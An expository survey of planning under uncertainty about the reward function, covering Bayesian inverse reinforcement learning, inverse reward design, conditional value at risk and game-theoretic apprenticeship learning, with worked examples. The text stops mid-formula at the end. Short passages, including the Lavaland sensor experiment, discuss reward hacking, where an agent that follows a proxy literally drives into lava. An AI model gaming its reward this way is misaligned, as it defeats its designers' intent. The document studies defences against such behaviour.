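# Risk-averse planning under reward uncertainty: inverse reward design, BROIL and randomised policies as hedges

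## Acting on a reward function one is unsure of

Risk-averse planning under reward uncertainty is the problem of choosing what to do when the measure of success is in doubt and a wrong guess about it could do harm. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, that measure is a reward function. It assigns a number to each action an agent can take, and the agent looks for behaviour that earns a high total. For many tasks it is hard to write a reward function that encourages only the behaviour people want, so researchers have developed methods that infer one from evidence, often from expert demonstrations. Because the evidence rarely singles out one reward function, the result is a probability distribution over candidates, called the reward posterior. The agent must then choose how to act without knowing which candidate is right.

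An agent that maximises its average return over the posterior weights a disaster under an unlikely candidate reward only by that candidate's probability. Some methods are more cautious. Inverse reward design starts from a reward that a person wrote and plans for the worst reward in a sample. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) proposed BROIL in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, which uses the average return over the worst part of the distribution. Economists have a parallel literature on ambiguity aversion, the caution people show when they do not know the odds.

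### Markov decision processes and occupancy measures

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a sequential decision. It consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a randomised policy chooses at random in at least one state. The return of a policy is the average total discounted reward from following it.

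A robot mower with discount factor γ = 0.5 starts in its shed, where at each step it can wait or cross a flower bed to the lawn. Once on the lawn, it mows for ever. Waiting earns 0, crossing earns −1, and each step of mowing earns 3. Crossing at once gives a return of −1 + 3 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 2, while waiting for ever gives 0.

The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. For the mower that crosses at once, this is 0 for waiting, 1 for crossing and 1 for mowing. Multiplying each number by its reward and adding the results gives the return again, −1 + 3 = 2. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, derives this identity in general and shows that the return is linear in the occupancy measure and, for a fixed policy, in the rewards. Most of the later mathematics depends on this linearity.

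Occupancy measures also describe randomised policies. A mower that tosses a fair coin at every step in the shed has an occupancy of 2/3 on each of the three actions, and so a return of 4/3. A mower that decides once, at the start, to cross immediately with probability 2/3 and otherwise wait for ever has the same occupancies and return. Mixing two policies like this mixes their occupancy measures in the same proportions, so the return of the mixture is the same weighted average of their returns.

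Brown and colleagues, like many others in the field, write the reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable properties of a state and action. The mower's reward has two features, bed crossings and steps of mowing, with weights −1 and 3. The occupancy measure depends on the policy and the environment but not on these weights, so the same behaviour can be evaluated under any candidate reward. A policy's "return under a reward" is what it would receive on average if that candidate were the true reward. If the bed holds rare plants and the true weight on crossing is −4, the mower that crosses at once has a return of −1 instead of 2.

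### From behaviour to a reward posterior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. This set is never small, and it always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy is optimal.

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this by giving up the search for a single reward. Their opening example is a process with four states in which the expert's policy keeps returning to one state, from which chance leads to any of three. A high reward at any one of the three would explain the behaviour. They therefore start from a prior distribution over rewards and treat each of the expert's actions as evidence. That takes a model of how an expert with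 a given reward behaves, and theirs, which is still the usual choice, is the Boltzmann model of a noisily rational expert:

P(action a in state s | reward R) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′)), with the sum over all actions a′.

Here Q(s, a) is the return under R from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The number β expresses confidence in the expert. When β = 0, the expert acts at random, and when β is large, the expert almost always takes the best action. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior probability of each reward by the probability of the observed actions under that reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

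Suppose a gardener operates the mower by hand, and the weight on crossing the bed is either −1 or −4, with equal prior probability. If the weight is −1, crossing now is worth 2 and waiting a step is worth 1. If it is −4, crossing is worth −1 and waiting is worth 0. With β = 1, the gardener waits with probability 0.27 if the weight is −1 and 0.73 if it is −4. Seeing the gardener wait once raises the probability of −4 from 0.5 to 0.73, and a second wait raises it to 0.88. In realistic problems the posterior has no such simple form, so most methods draw a large sample of N rewards from it and give each draw probability 1/N.

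Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish uncertainty about the reward that comes from having few demonstrations from uncertainty that remains however many there are. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, show that even complete knowledge of a Boltzmann expert's policy leaves exactly two kinds of change to the reward undetectable. One moves reward between the possible next states of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same. The other, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any function of the state. Along a path these additions cancel, except for −Φ at the start, so every policy's return from that start shifts by the same amount.

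Neither change affects which policy is best in the environment where the expert acted, so the ambiguity is harmless for finding an optimal policy there, but not once the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that two rewards that no amount of such data could tell apart in one environment can differ arbitrarily in another, wherever the transition probabilities differ. The proof applies to rewards that depend on the next state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) showed in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that demonstrations under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, narrow down the candidates. Without such demonstrations, the disagreements between candidate rewards that affect a plan come mostly from limited data and from states the expert never visited. In the gridworlds (small maps of cells) that Bajgar and colleagues used, the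 demonstrations covered at most 25 of 64 states.

Another difficulty is that real people are not Boltzmann experts. They discount the future differently from the standard model and are often sensitive to risk. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be free of such errors. A posterior built on a wrong model can be narrow and mistaken, and the mistake cannot be detected from the posterior alone. Planning cautiously with respect to the posterior protects against the rewards it contains, but not against a true reward to which it gives no weight.

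### Why the average ignores the spread

Write u for a policy's occupancy measure and R for the uncertain reward, each as a list with one number per state and action. The return under R is u · R, the sum of the products. Since u does not depend on which reward is true, the average over the posterior is

E[u · R] = u · E[R].

The right-hand side is the same policy's return under the posterior mean reward, so maximising expected return over the posterior is equivalent to planning for that mean reward.

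Ramachandran and Amir prove a version of this in terms of losses: the best policy for the mean reward also minimises the expected loss relative to what an agent who knew the true reward could have achieved. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the same result from the same linearity and calls this expected loss Bayesian regret. Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem for every norm of the losses across starting states, which is too broad. The argument works for the plain sum, but the result can fail for other norms, such as the largest loss.

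This equivalence reduces a problem with thousands of candidate rewards to an ordinary one with a single reward. Grand-Clément shows that an ordinary problem always has a deterministic optimal policy, so a planner of this kind never needs to randomise. However, only the mean of the candidate rewards affects its choice. If the weight on crossing the flower bed is equally likely to be −1 or −4, the mean is −2.5, crossing at once has an expected return of 0.5, and the mower crosses. It would also cross if the weight were certain to be −2.5, or if the weight were 0 with probability 0.99 and −250 with probability 0.01, although in the last case it would run a 1 per cent risk of a return of −247.

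All this assumes that the agent chooses its plan once. An agent that can learn about the reward while acting will behave differently under different candidates, so its occupancy measure varies with R and we can no longer factor it out of the average. The spread of the candidates then matters even to a risk-neutral agent, because it determines how much there is to learn.

### Conditional value at risk

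To make a plan sensitive to the spread, a planner needs a measure that gives bad cases extra weight. The most extreme measure counts only the worst case, and choosing the option with the best worst case is called maximin. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) ranges from the mean to the worst case, depending on its level α. In BROIL's convention, it is the average of the worst (1 − α) share of outcomes, so a higher α is more cautious. Other writers use the share itself as the level, or apply CVaR to losses instead of returns.

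Suppose a policy has returns of −10, 1, 2, 3 and 4 under five equally likely rewards.

- At α = 0, CVaR is the average of all five, which is 0.
- At α = 0.6 it is the average of the worst two, (−10 + 1) / 2 = −4.5.
- At α = 0.8 only the worst remains, and CVaR is −10.

When the level α falls partway through one of the five outcomes, only part of that outcome's probability counts towards the average. At α = 0.7, the worst 30 per cent includes all of the probability of −10 and half the probability of 1, so the average is (0.2 × −10 + 0.1 × 1) / 0.3, or about −6.3.

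Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, introduced the technique of optimising this quantity for financial portfolios. They preferred it to plain value at risk, the threshold at which the bad tail begins. At α = 0.6 the value at risk of the five returns is 2, and it would still be 2 if the −10 became −1,000. CVaR would fall from −4.5 to −499.5. A common textbook definition, the average of all outcomes at or below the threshold, goes wrong on a finite sample: here it would take in three returns instead of two and give about −2.3. Brown and colleagues therefore use a formula that is valid for any distribution of returns X:

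CVaR = the maximum over σ of σ − E[max(0, σ − X)] / (1 − α).

For the five returns at α = 0.6, σ = 1 gives 1 − 2.2 / 0.4 = −4.5, as it should.

How much a plan changes when CVaR replaces the mean as the objective depends on the posterior. Bajgar and colleagues compared policies that maximise the mean with policies that maximise the average of the worst tenth of returns (α = 0.9 in the convention used here) on 100 random gridworlds. They scaled returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. With their most accurate posterior, the cautious policies scored about 4 points lower on average and about 2 points higher in the worst tenth, a gain no larger than the standard errors. Under the true reward, the two kinds of policy did about equally well, at 75.8 and 75.4. The rewards in these gridworlds came from a normal distribution, which seldom produces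 the rare, extreme losses that CVaR is meant to guard against.

### The two-reward example

One small example captures most of the dispute. Two reward functions, R1 and R2, are equally likely, and an agent must make a single choice among three actions. Action A returns 1 under R1 and 0 under R2, action B does the reverse, and action C returns 0.4 under both. If the prior was even, seeing an expert choose A once and B once would leave the two reward functions equally likely.

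| Option | Under R1 | Under R2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A planner who maximises expected return is indifferent between A, B and the coin, and rejects C. A planner who cares about the worst case and considers only single actions takes C. Once randomised policies are allowed, the coin has a better worst case than any single action and the same average return as A or B. CVaR gives the same ranking at every level from 0.5 upwards, with values of 0 for A and B, 0.4 for C and 0.5 for the coin. Grand-Clément gives the same example without C. If the agent chooses A with probability x, the worst case is proportional to the smaller of x and 1 − x, which is largest when x is one half.

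Suppose the agent in the example faces the choice between A and B repeatedly, forever, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9, and sees the rewards it collects. Grand-Clément points out that one coin toss then reveals which reward function is true, after which the agent can take the right action every time. Its expected discounted total is 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, compared with 5 for an agent that keeps tossing the coin without observing its rewards.

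*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the objection that the best policy for the mean reward may be inconsistent with the demonstrator's behaviour. If C's return is raised to 0.6, for example, C becomes the best action on average, although it is the best under neither R1 nor R2. This is a good reason not to take the mean as a guess at what the expert wants. But C is still the right choice for someone who has to act without knowing which reward is true and who cares about the average.

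With C back at 0.4, the example raises two questions. The first is when a cautious planner will toss the coin. Here it does so because A and B fail under different rewards and the safe action is poor, but a realistic problem has many states and thousands of candidate rewards, and it is not obvious how often the same thing happens there. The second is whether the coin should count as protection at all. The 0.5 in the last row is an average over the toss. The agent actually does either A or B, and whichever reward is true, its return is 1 or 0 with equal probability, whereas C gives 0.4 for certain. The coin looks safe if one averages over the toss and then takes the worst reward. If one takes the worst combination of toss and reward, the coin scores 0, the same as A.

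## Inverse reward design and planning for the worst sampled reward

A written reward function, like a demonstration, is evidence about a reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written function only as an observation about what the designer wants, whereas engineers usually treat it as the definition of the task. A designer writes a reward with certain environments in mind and checks that it leads to good behaviour in them. The written reward, or proxy, therefore gives information about what the designer wants in those environments, but little about anything they did not contain.

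"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps of grass and dirt. The robot later meets lava, which Alice never thought about, and may drive straight into it if it takes her reward literally. A robot that takes account of the test maps can infer that Alice may well have meant a reward with a heavy penalty for lava, because that reward would have produced exactly the same behaviour on those maps.

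*Inverse Reward Design* compares this to how people interpret speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant all would have said so. In inverse reward design, the alternatives are the other rewards the designer could have written.

In the doctoral thesis *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) argues that a proxy reward is worth writing even if the robot will not obey it, because people often cannot produce good behaviour themselves. For example, nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by setting its motor currents by hand, but a person can write a reward for it. The resulting behaviour will at least be the best possible under some reward.

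### The designer model

Write v for the feature weights in the proxy and w for a candidate set of true weights. Let φ(v) be the total of each feature that the robot would collect, on average, if it followed v in the training environment. Then w · φ(v) is the return under w of the behaviour that v produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer whose true weights are w writes v with probability

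P(v | w) = exp(β w · φ(v)) / Z(w), where Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · φ(v′)) over every proxy v′ the designer could have written.

This is the Boltzmann model of the noisily rational expert again, with "write down the reward v" in place of an action. The parameter β now expresses confidence in the designer. Bayes' rule gives the posterior:

P(w | v) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · φ(v)) / Z(w).

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, one over dirt and one over grass, and half of all possible proxies send the robot each way. Under one candidate reward the dirt route is worth 1 and the grass route 0, and under another the values are swapped. Alice's proxy sends the robot over the dirt. With equal priors and β = 1, the posterior probability of the candidate that favours dirt is e / (e + 1), or 0.73. With β = 5, the probability is 0.993.

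Two versions of the dirt-favouring candidate, one with a weight of −10 on lava and one with +10, explain Alice's choice equally well. Neither training route touches lava, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero everywhere in the formula, including in Z(w), and the relative probability of the two versions stays the same as in the prior. This holds for any feature that is absent from training, whatever weight the proxy gives it. With inverse reward design, the robot therefore ignores the proxy's weight on lava, but any reason to avoid lava has to come from the prior or from planning for the worst case.

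### Two ways to approximate the normalising constant

The constant Z(w) prevents a candidate from gaining probability simply because it values everything highly. Without it, a candidate under which both routes are worth 100 would have an enormous probability. Z(w) removes this advantage because every alternative proxy would also have scored 100 under that candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that adding a constant to the features in the training environment does not change the posterior.

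Computing Z(w) exactly is infeasible in most problems, because the sum runs over all possible proxies and each term requires solving a planning problem to find out what the robot would do. Statisticians call this kind of posterior doubly intractable, because both the likelihood and the posterior have normalizing constants that are hard to compute.

One approximation uses a random sample of proxies. The robot plans once for each sampled proxy, stores the resulting feature totals, and sums over the sample. The authors found that it helped to add the candidate w itself to the sum, and the thesis suggests why. The largest term dominates a sum of exponentials, and by definition no proxy produces behaviour that scores higher under w than w does. Each new candidate then costs one more planning problem. (The 2017 paper prints the added term without its exponential, which the thesis corrects.)

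The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies by a sum over trajectories, meaning the paths the robot could take through the training environment:

Z(w) ≈ (sum over trajectories ξ of exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β.

With this constant, the posterior is the same as that of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method that assumes an expert follows each trajectory with probability proportional to exp(w · φ(ξ)). The robot works out what it would do in training if it followed the proxy, treats that behaviour as β expert demonstrations, and infers the reward from them. A larger β represents more confidence in the designer.

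The two constants can give noticeably different answers. Take β = 5 and add a candidate that is indifferent between dirt and grass. An indifferent designer would write a dirt-favouring proxy half the time, so the exact model makes Alice's choice only about twice as likely under the dirt-favouring candidate as under the indifferent one (0.993 against 0.5). If the proxy counts as five demonstrations, the likelihood is that of five dirt routes in a row, which is almost seven times as high under the dirt-favouring candidate (0.209 against 0.031). Treating the proxy as demonstrations can therefore make the robot more certain about the terrain it has seen. It doesn't change what the robot infers about lava, whose weight drops out either way.

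### Planning for the worst sample

*Inverse Reward Design* describes in an appendix how to plan with the posterior, which does not itself determine a policy. Maximising the average return would discard the uncertainty in the posterior, so the method samples weights w₁, …, w_N from it and plans for the worst of them, in one of two ways.

The trajectory-wide version chooses the trajectory ξ that maximises

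min over i of w_i · φ(ξ).

A single sampled reward has to account for the whole trajectory, and the planner looks for the trajectory whose worst total is highest. The per-step version maximises

the sum, over the states s in ξ, of min over i of w_i · φ(s).

Here each state receives its own worst reward, which may come from a different sample in each state. A sum of minima can never exceed the minimum of the sums, so the per-step version is more conservative in the sense that it gives every trajectory an equal or lower value.

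The difference matters when a sample is small. Suppose the robot has drawn two rewards. One gives lava a weight of −2 and the target a weight of 5, and the other gives lava +1 and the target 1. The robot can cross one cell of lava to the target or take a detour that reduces the return by 1 under both rewards.

| Route | Lava −2, target 5 | Lava +1, target 1 | Worst total | Total of per-step minima |
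|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the lava | 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Around it | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The trajectory-wide planner drives through the lava. The only sample that penalises lava also gives the target a very high weight, which offsets the penalty. A third sample with lava at −2 and the target at 1 would have made this planner avoid the lava, but it was not drawn. The per-step planner combines the low lava weight from one sample with the low target weight from the other, and goes around.

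Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the per-step and trajectory-wide minimums before their main experiment and found the per-step minimum substantially more robust. They hypothesise that this is because the per-step minimum needs a sample that captures the worst case for only one type of terrain, while the trajectory-wide minimum needs a single sample that captures the worst case for every type at once. For example, if there are three types of terrain with independent weights, and a "bad" weight is one in the lowest tenth, then 50 samples have a 99.5 per cent chance of including a bad weight for any given type, but only about a 5 per cent chance of including a sample that is bad for all three. So the advantage of the per-step version may come largely from poor sampling, and a larger or better sample could reduce it.

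The planner also needs a reference point, because the plan with the best worst case, unlike the plan with the best average, depends on where each candidate reward has its zero. "Inverse Reward Design" compares three reference points, and measuring rewards relative to the average features of the training behaviour worked best.

### Which version can hedge

In the two-reward example, both versions choose C if the agent must pick a single action, but they choose differently if it may randomise between actions.

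Under the per-step minimum, actions A and B each have a fixed reward of 0, their worst value. Tossing a coin between them also gives 0, so the planner still chooses C. In general, once the planner has replaced each state's reward with its minimum over the sample, it has an ordinary problem with one known reward and, like a planner that uses the mean, never needs to randomise.

The per-step planner also misses hedges that involve no randomness. Suppose the agent makes the choice twice, without discounting and without seeing any rewards in between. Doing A and then B returns 1 in total whichever reward is true, while doing C twice returns 0.8. The trajectory-wide planner takes A and then B, but the per-step planner takes C twice because it ignores that A and B cannot both fail. Taking the worst case at each step makes the planner robust to sampling, but it also makes it plan against combinations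 of rewards that no candidate contains.

The trajectory-wide minimum is less clear-cut, because the paper's formula and its cited solution method cover different options. The formula ranges over single trajectories, which rules out randomising between them. For the solution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues refer to a linear programme that Umar Syed, Michael Bowling and Robert Schapire set out in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008). Such a programme finds the occupancy measure u that gives the largest number t such that u · w_i is at least t for every sampled reward. Randomised policies also have occupancy measures, so the solution may be a randomised policy.

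In the two-reward example, let a, b and c be the probabilities of the three actions. The constraints are t ≤ a + 0.4c under R1 and t ≤ b + 0.4c under R2. Adding them gives 2t ≤ a + b + 0.8c, which equals 1 − 0.2c because the probabilities sum to 1. The best value is therefore t = 0.5, with c = 0 and an even chance of A or B. Implementing the cited method gives this random choice, whereas implementing the formula gives C.

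*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* describes earlier methods that output a mixture, which picks one of several policies at random. It replaces the mixture with a single stationary policy, which depends only on the current state. A stationary policy can still choose randomly among actions in a given state. In any case, the Lavaland experiments probably provide no evidence about randomisation. Their comparison was meant to find the best planner for the main experiment, and the per-step planner did best.

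### The Lavaland experiments

Lavaland is a gridworld in which the robot moves in four directions over dirt, grass, lava and target cells. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared a robot that obeyed the proxy literally with robots that used each of the two approximations to inverse reward design, and recorded the share of runs in which each entered lava.

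In two versions of the task, the robot had a feature for each type of terrain. The first version tested for side effects, and lava had its own feature, which was always zero in training. The second tested for reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way the designer did not intend. The robot had two sensors that agreed on every training map, but on the test maps lava looked like a target to the first sensor and like grass to the second. A proxy that relies on the first sensor sends a literal robot into the lava whenever the false target is closer. Since the sensors agreed in training, a reward that relies on the second sensor is just as probable, so the cautious robot goes to a target that both sensors register as a target. "Inverse Reward Design" describes this as hedging between the sensors. It resembles choosing C, an option that is acceptable under both rewards, more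 than tossing a coin.

In the remaining two versions, the robot saw 50 numbers for each cell instead of its terrain features. The numbers were drawn from a normal distribution that depended on the terrain, and none was labelled as lava. The designer valued a target cell at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2. In the "raw observations" version, the proxy was a linear regression fitted to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the "classifier features" version, the robot first classified each cell as one of those three terrains, and the proxy then assigned that terrain's value.

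Inverse reward design reduced the share of runs that entered lava in both the side-effect and reward-hacking versions of the experiment. The paper describes this result as reliable when the features are simple indicators of terrain. The literal robot entered lava in at most 40 per cent of runs in those two versions. The result was essentially the same with raw observations, even though nobody had told the robot that lava existed.

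Every method did much worse with classifier features. A classifier whose only labels are dirt, grass and target has to give lava one of them, and on a map with several lava cells there is a good chance that it labels at least one as a target. The literal robot then heads for that cell. Inverse reward design also suffers, because it infers the reward from behaviour that already relies on the classifier's labels. It has to find a linear reward on the raw numbers that reproduces this behaviour, and also estimate how uncertain that reward is. This failure is relevant to real systems because they usually pass their observations through a learned classifier.

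The main experiment measured only whether the robot entered lava. A robot that never moved would have had a perfect score, so the results do not show how much useful work the robot gave up by being cautious. Caution was also easy on these maps because lava covered only one cell in twenty. The robot could usually find a path much like the ones it had taken in training, as "Inverse Reward Design" points out when discussing the choice of reference point.

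"Inverse Reward Design" lists other limits of the method. It cannot work well unless the prior gives weight to something close to the true reward. For instance, if the robot saw each terrain as a colour with red, green and blue values, probably no linear reward on those values would express what Alice wants. The method also models the designer's mistakes as independent random errors, but real designers may repeat the same mistake. Inference also requires solving many planning problems, which is slow in a large environment.

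### The pot of gold, and asking the designer

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main objection to their own planner is that it avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. If lava may have a weight of −10 or +10, so may a giant pot of gold that never appeared in training. Both have the same posterior, with a minimum of −10, so the robot avoids both. Refining the planner cannot fix this, because the robot has no information to distinguish lava from gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected follow-up questions to the designer to solve the problem.

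*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) introduces a way to ask designers about the reward they intend. In its example, Alice is designing the reward for an assistant that books flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right flight from a training list, but because that flight is nonstop and in the daytime, she never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. Ordinary inverse reward design can infer only that the chosen flight was the best on the list. In active inverse reward design, Alice also chooses which she prefers from a small set of reward functions, even if none of them is good. If one would book a cheap overnight flight and another a more expensive daytime flight, her choice shows how she feels about flying overnight.

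The program picks the question with the highest expected information gain, which is its uncertainty about Alice's answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if her true reward were known. Without the subtraction, the program would favour questions that Alice answers at random. Small sets also make the normalising constant quick to compute, because it sums over only a handful of proxies.

Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on lists of 100 flights with 20 features each and on a 10 × 10 gridworld, with simulated designers who followed the assumed model. As few as five small questions, chosen at random, led to better performance in new environments than full inverse reward design, and carefully chosen questions improved performance further. When the true reward was quadratic but the program assumed a linear one, its posterior was narrow and centred on the wrong answer, and it performed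 poorly in new environments.

However, the method does not resolve the pot-of-gold objection. If a feature is absent from the training environment, no choice between rewards can reveal its weight, because every reward leads to behaviour that never involves the feature. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge this, with lava as their example. Their planner uses the posterior mean, so it would not be cautious about lava either.

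Designers can also write rewards for more than one environment. In the thesis, Hadfield-Menell describes an experiment in which people used sliders to design rewards for five gridworlds. They wrote either one reward that had to work in all five or a separate reward for each. When the rewards were separate, the program multiplied their likelihoods to get a single posterior. Writing separate rewards was faster, people found it easier, and the robot did better in 100 new environments. Most of this work uses simulated designers, but this experiment used real people. However, the experimenters showed them the behaviour to aim for instead of letting them choose it.

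*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) combines queries to the designer with risk-averse planning. The agent starts work with an uncertain posterior over rewards and a risk-averse planner. It stores the environments it meets and, after collecting a batch, asks the designer to choose between rewards in each one, so the queries cover new features as the agent encounters them. In 12 × 12 gridworlds with a simulated designer, an agent that asked about a single environment came close to the best performance after about 50 answers but never found the true reward exactly. An agent that asked about batches found it after 10 to 30 answers, and needed fewer when the batches were larger or more numerous. It needed about 40 when each new batch introduced features it had never seen.

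Liampas also compared four cautious planners. Two used the per-step minimum reward over 10 or 100 samples, and two used each state's average reward minus either 1 or 100 times its variance. Subtracting 1 times the variance gave the best combination of high reward and low uncertainty. In the experiment with new features, caution roughly halved the variance of the agent's returns while the agent was still very unsure of the reward. But all the planners suffered to some degree from what Liampas calls blindness to success, in which an agent ignores its goal and stays near the start because the cells there appear safe. Caution greatly reduced reward while the agent was uncertain, but this loss disappeared at about the time the incautious planner also became optimal.

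A variance penalty, unlike the minimum, penalises returns above the mean as well as those below it. Suppose an action returns 1 under one sampled reward and 0 under another, and the two rewards are equally likely. Its mean return is 0.5 and its variance is 0.25, so with a penalty of 100 times the variance it scores −24.5. The planner would then prefer an action that returns −24 under both rewards, although that is far worse in either case. Liampas notes this danger for very large penalties. A planner that takes the minimum may be too cautious, but it never prefers an action that is worse under every sampled reward.

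### How many samples to draw

Planning for the worst sampled reward has no explicit setting for caution, so in practice the number of samples determines how cautious the planner is. The planner considers only the rewards in the sample and gives each one full weight, however improbable it is. A reward with a posterior probability of 0.001 has about a 10 per cent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of appearing at least once among 100 samples, and about an 86 per cent chance among 2,000.

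In the thesis, Hadfield-Menell acknowledges that the result depends on the sample size, and describes the worst sampled return as an approximation to value at risk. For a fixed trajectory, the share of the posterior below the worst of N draws is 1/(N + 1) on average, or about 9 per cent for 10 samples, 1 per cent for 100 and 0.05 per cent for 2,000. Increasing the sample size to get a more accurate answer therefore also makes the robot more cautious.

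The planner's caution can keep growing as the number of samples increases. If the weight on an unfamiliar terrain has a normal distribution, the worst of 100 draws lies about 2.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the worst of 1,000 about 3.2. A terrain with an average weight of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 therefore looks worth crossing with 100 samples but not with 1,000. With enough samples, such a planner will avoid anything whose weight is at all uncertain. Liampas's comparison of 10 samples with 100 was thus in effect a comparison of two levels of risk aversion.

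One way around this is to specify the set of rewards the plan should guard against instead of sampling them. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) uses the set of all possible true rewards whose correlation with the proxy has a given value r. The policy maximises its return under whichever of these rewards is worst for it. The level of caution then depends on r, which a designer can state and defend, and not on how many rewards were sampled. Across a wide range of correlations, the resulting policies had higher average reward and lower variance than those trained with ORPO, an earlier method that penalises a policy for straying from the behaviour of a trusted one.

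Another way is to keep the posterior and replace the minimum with CVaR. Suppose the two-reward example also has a third reward, R3, with a probability of 0.001, under which C returns −1 and A and B return 0. R1 and R2 share the remaining probability equally. A planner that considers only single actions and takes the worst of 100 sampled rewards will choose C about 90 per cent of the time. With 2,000 samples it will choose C only about 14 per cent of the time, although the problem is the same. CVaR at α = 0.9 gives C a value of 0.386, slightly less than the 0.4 it had without R3, and gives A and B 0. A larger sample makes these estimates more precise, and a planner using CVaR continues to choose C.

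## Robust imitation learning, from maximin to conditional value at risk

The linear programme that *Inverse Reward Design* cites for its trajectory-wide planner comes from apprenticeship learning, in which an agent watches an expert and tries to do at least as well without knowing the reward. Researchers in this field were planning for the worst possible reward ten years before that paper. BROIL belongs to the same line of work, but it replaces the worst case with a combination of the average and CVaR.

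Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced apprenticeship learning in 2004, using feature matching. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and looked for a policy whose average discounted feature totals equal the expert's. Two policies with the same totals have the same return whatever the weights are, so the learner does as well as the expert without finding out what the expert wants. But it also does no better, so if the expert drives into other cars, the learner will too.

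### Apprenticeship learning as a game

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this upper limit by treating the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The learner picks a policy and an adversary picks the feature weights w. The learner's payoff is its own return minus the expert's under those weights. If μ stands for the feature totals of the learner's policy and μ_E for the expert's, the value of the game is

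v* = max over policies of min over w of (w · μ − w · μ_E).

The adversary can choose any non-negative weights that sum to 1. This restriction gives the learner some prior knowledge, because whoever sets up the problem has to define each feature so that more of it is better. A driving task, for instance, would count time without collisions instead of the number of collisions.

The value v* is never negative, since the learner can always copy the expert. It is positive when some policy beats the expert on every feature, and such a policy is better than the expert's whatever the true weights are. In the two-reward example, the returns under R1 and R2 can serve as the two features. An expert who always takes C has a total of 0.4 on each. Choosing between A and B with a fair coin gives 0.5 on each, so v* is 0.1. If the expert takes A and B half the time each, no policy improves on both totals,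 and v* is 0.

Demonstrations in this game only determine the expert's totals, which the learner has to equal or exceed. They do not give a reward posterior that makes some weights more probable than others, and the adversary can choose weights under which the expert's behaviour makes no sense. Syed and Schapire also describe a version with no expert, in which μ_E is zero and the learner maximises its worst return over all permitted weights.

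### Solving the game with multiplicative weights

Written out as a table, the game has one column for every deterministic policy. An 8 × 8 gridworld with four actions has 4⁶⁴ of them, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Syed and Schapire therefore use an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire had developed for very large games:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find the best policy for the reward that these weights define, which is an ordinary planning problem.
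3. Reduce the weight of each feature according to how well that policy does on it compared with the expert, and rescale the weights to sum to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for T rounds.
5. Return a mixture that picks one of the T policies at random, with equal probabilities, and follows it from then on.

In the two-reward example without an expert, both features begin with a weight of 0.5, so A and B are each worth 0.5 and C is worth 0.4. Suppose the algorithm picks A, which earns 1 under R1 and nothing under R2. The weight on R1 then shrinks, say by a factor of 0.9. After rescaling, the weights are 0.47 and 0.53, and B is the best action. When the algorithm picks B, the weight on R2 shrinks by the same factor and the two weights are equal again. The algorithm continues to alternate between A and B, and its final mixture is the fair coin. It never picks C, because at least one of A and B is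 always worth 0.5 or more.

With enough rounds and demonstrations, the mixture satisfies, with high probability,

return of the mixture ≥ return of the expert + v* − ε

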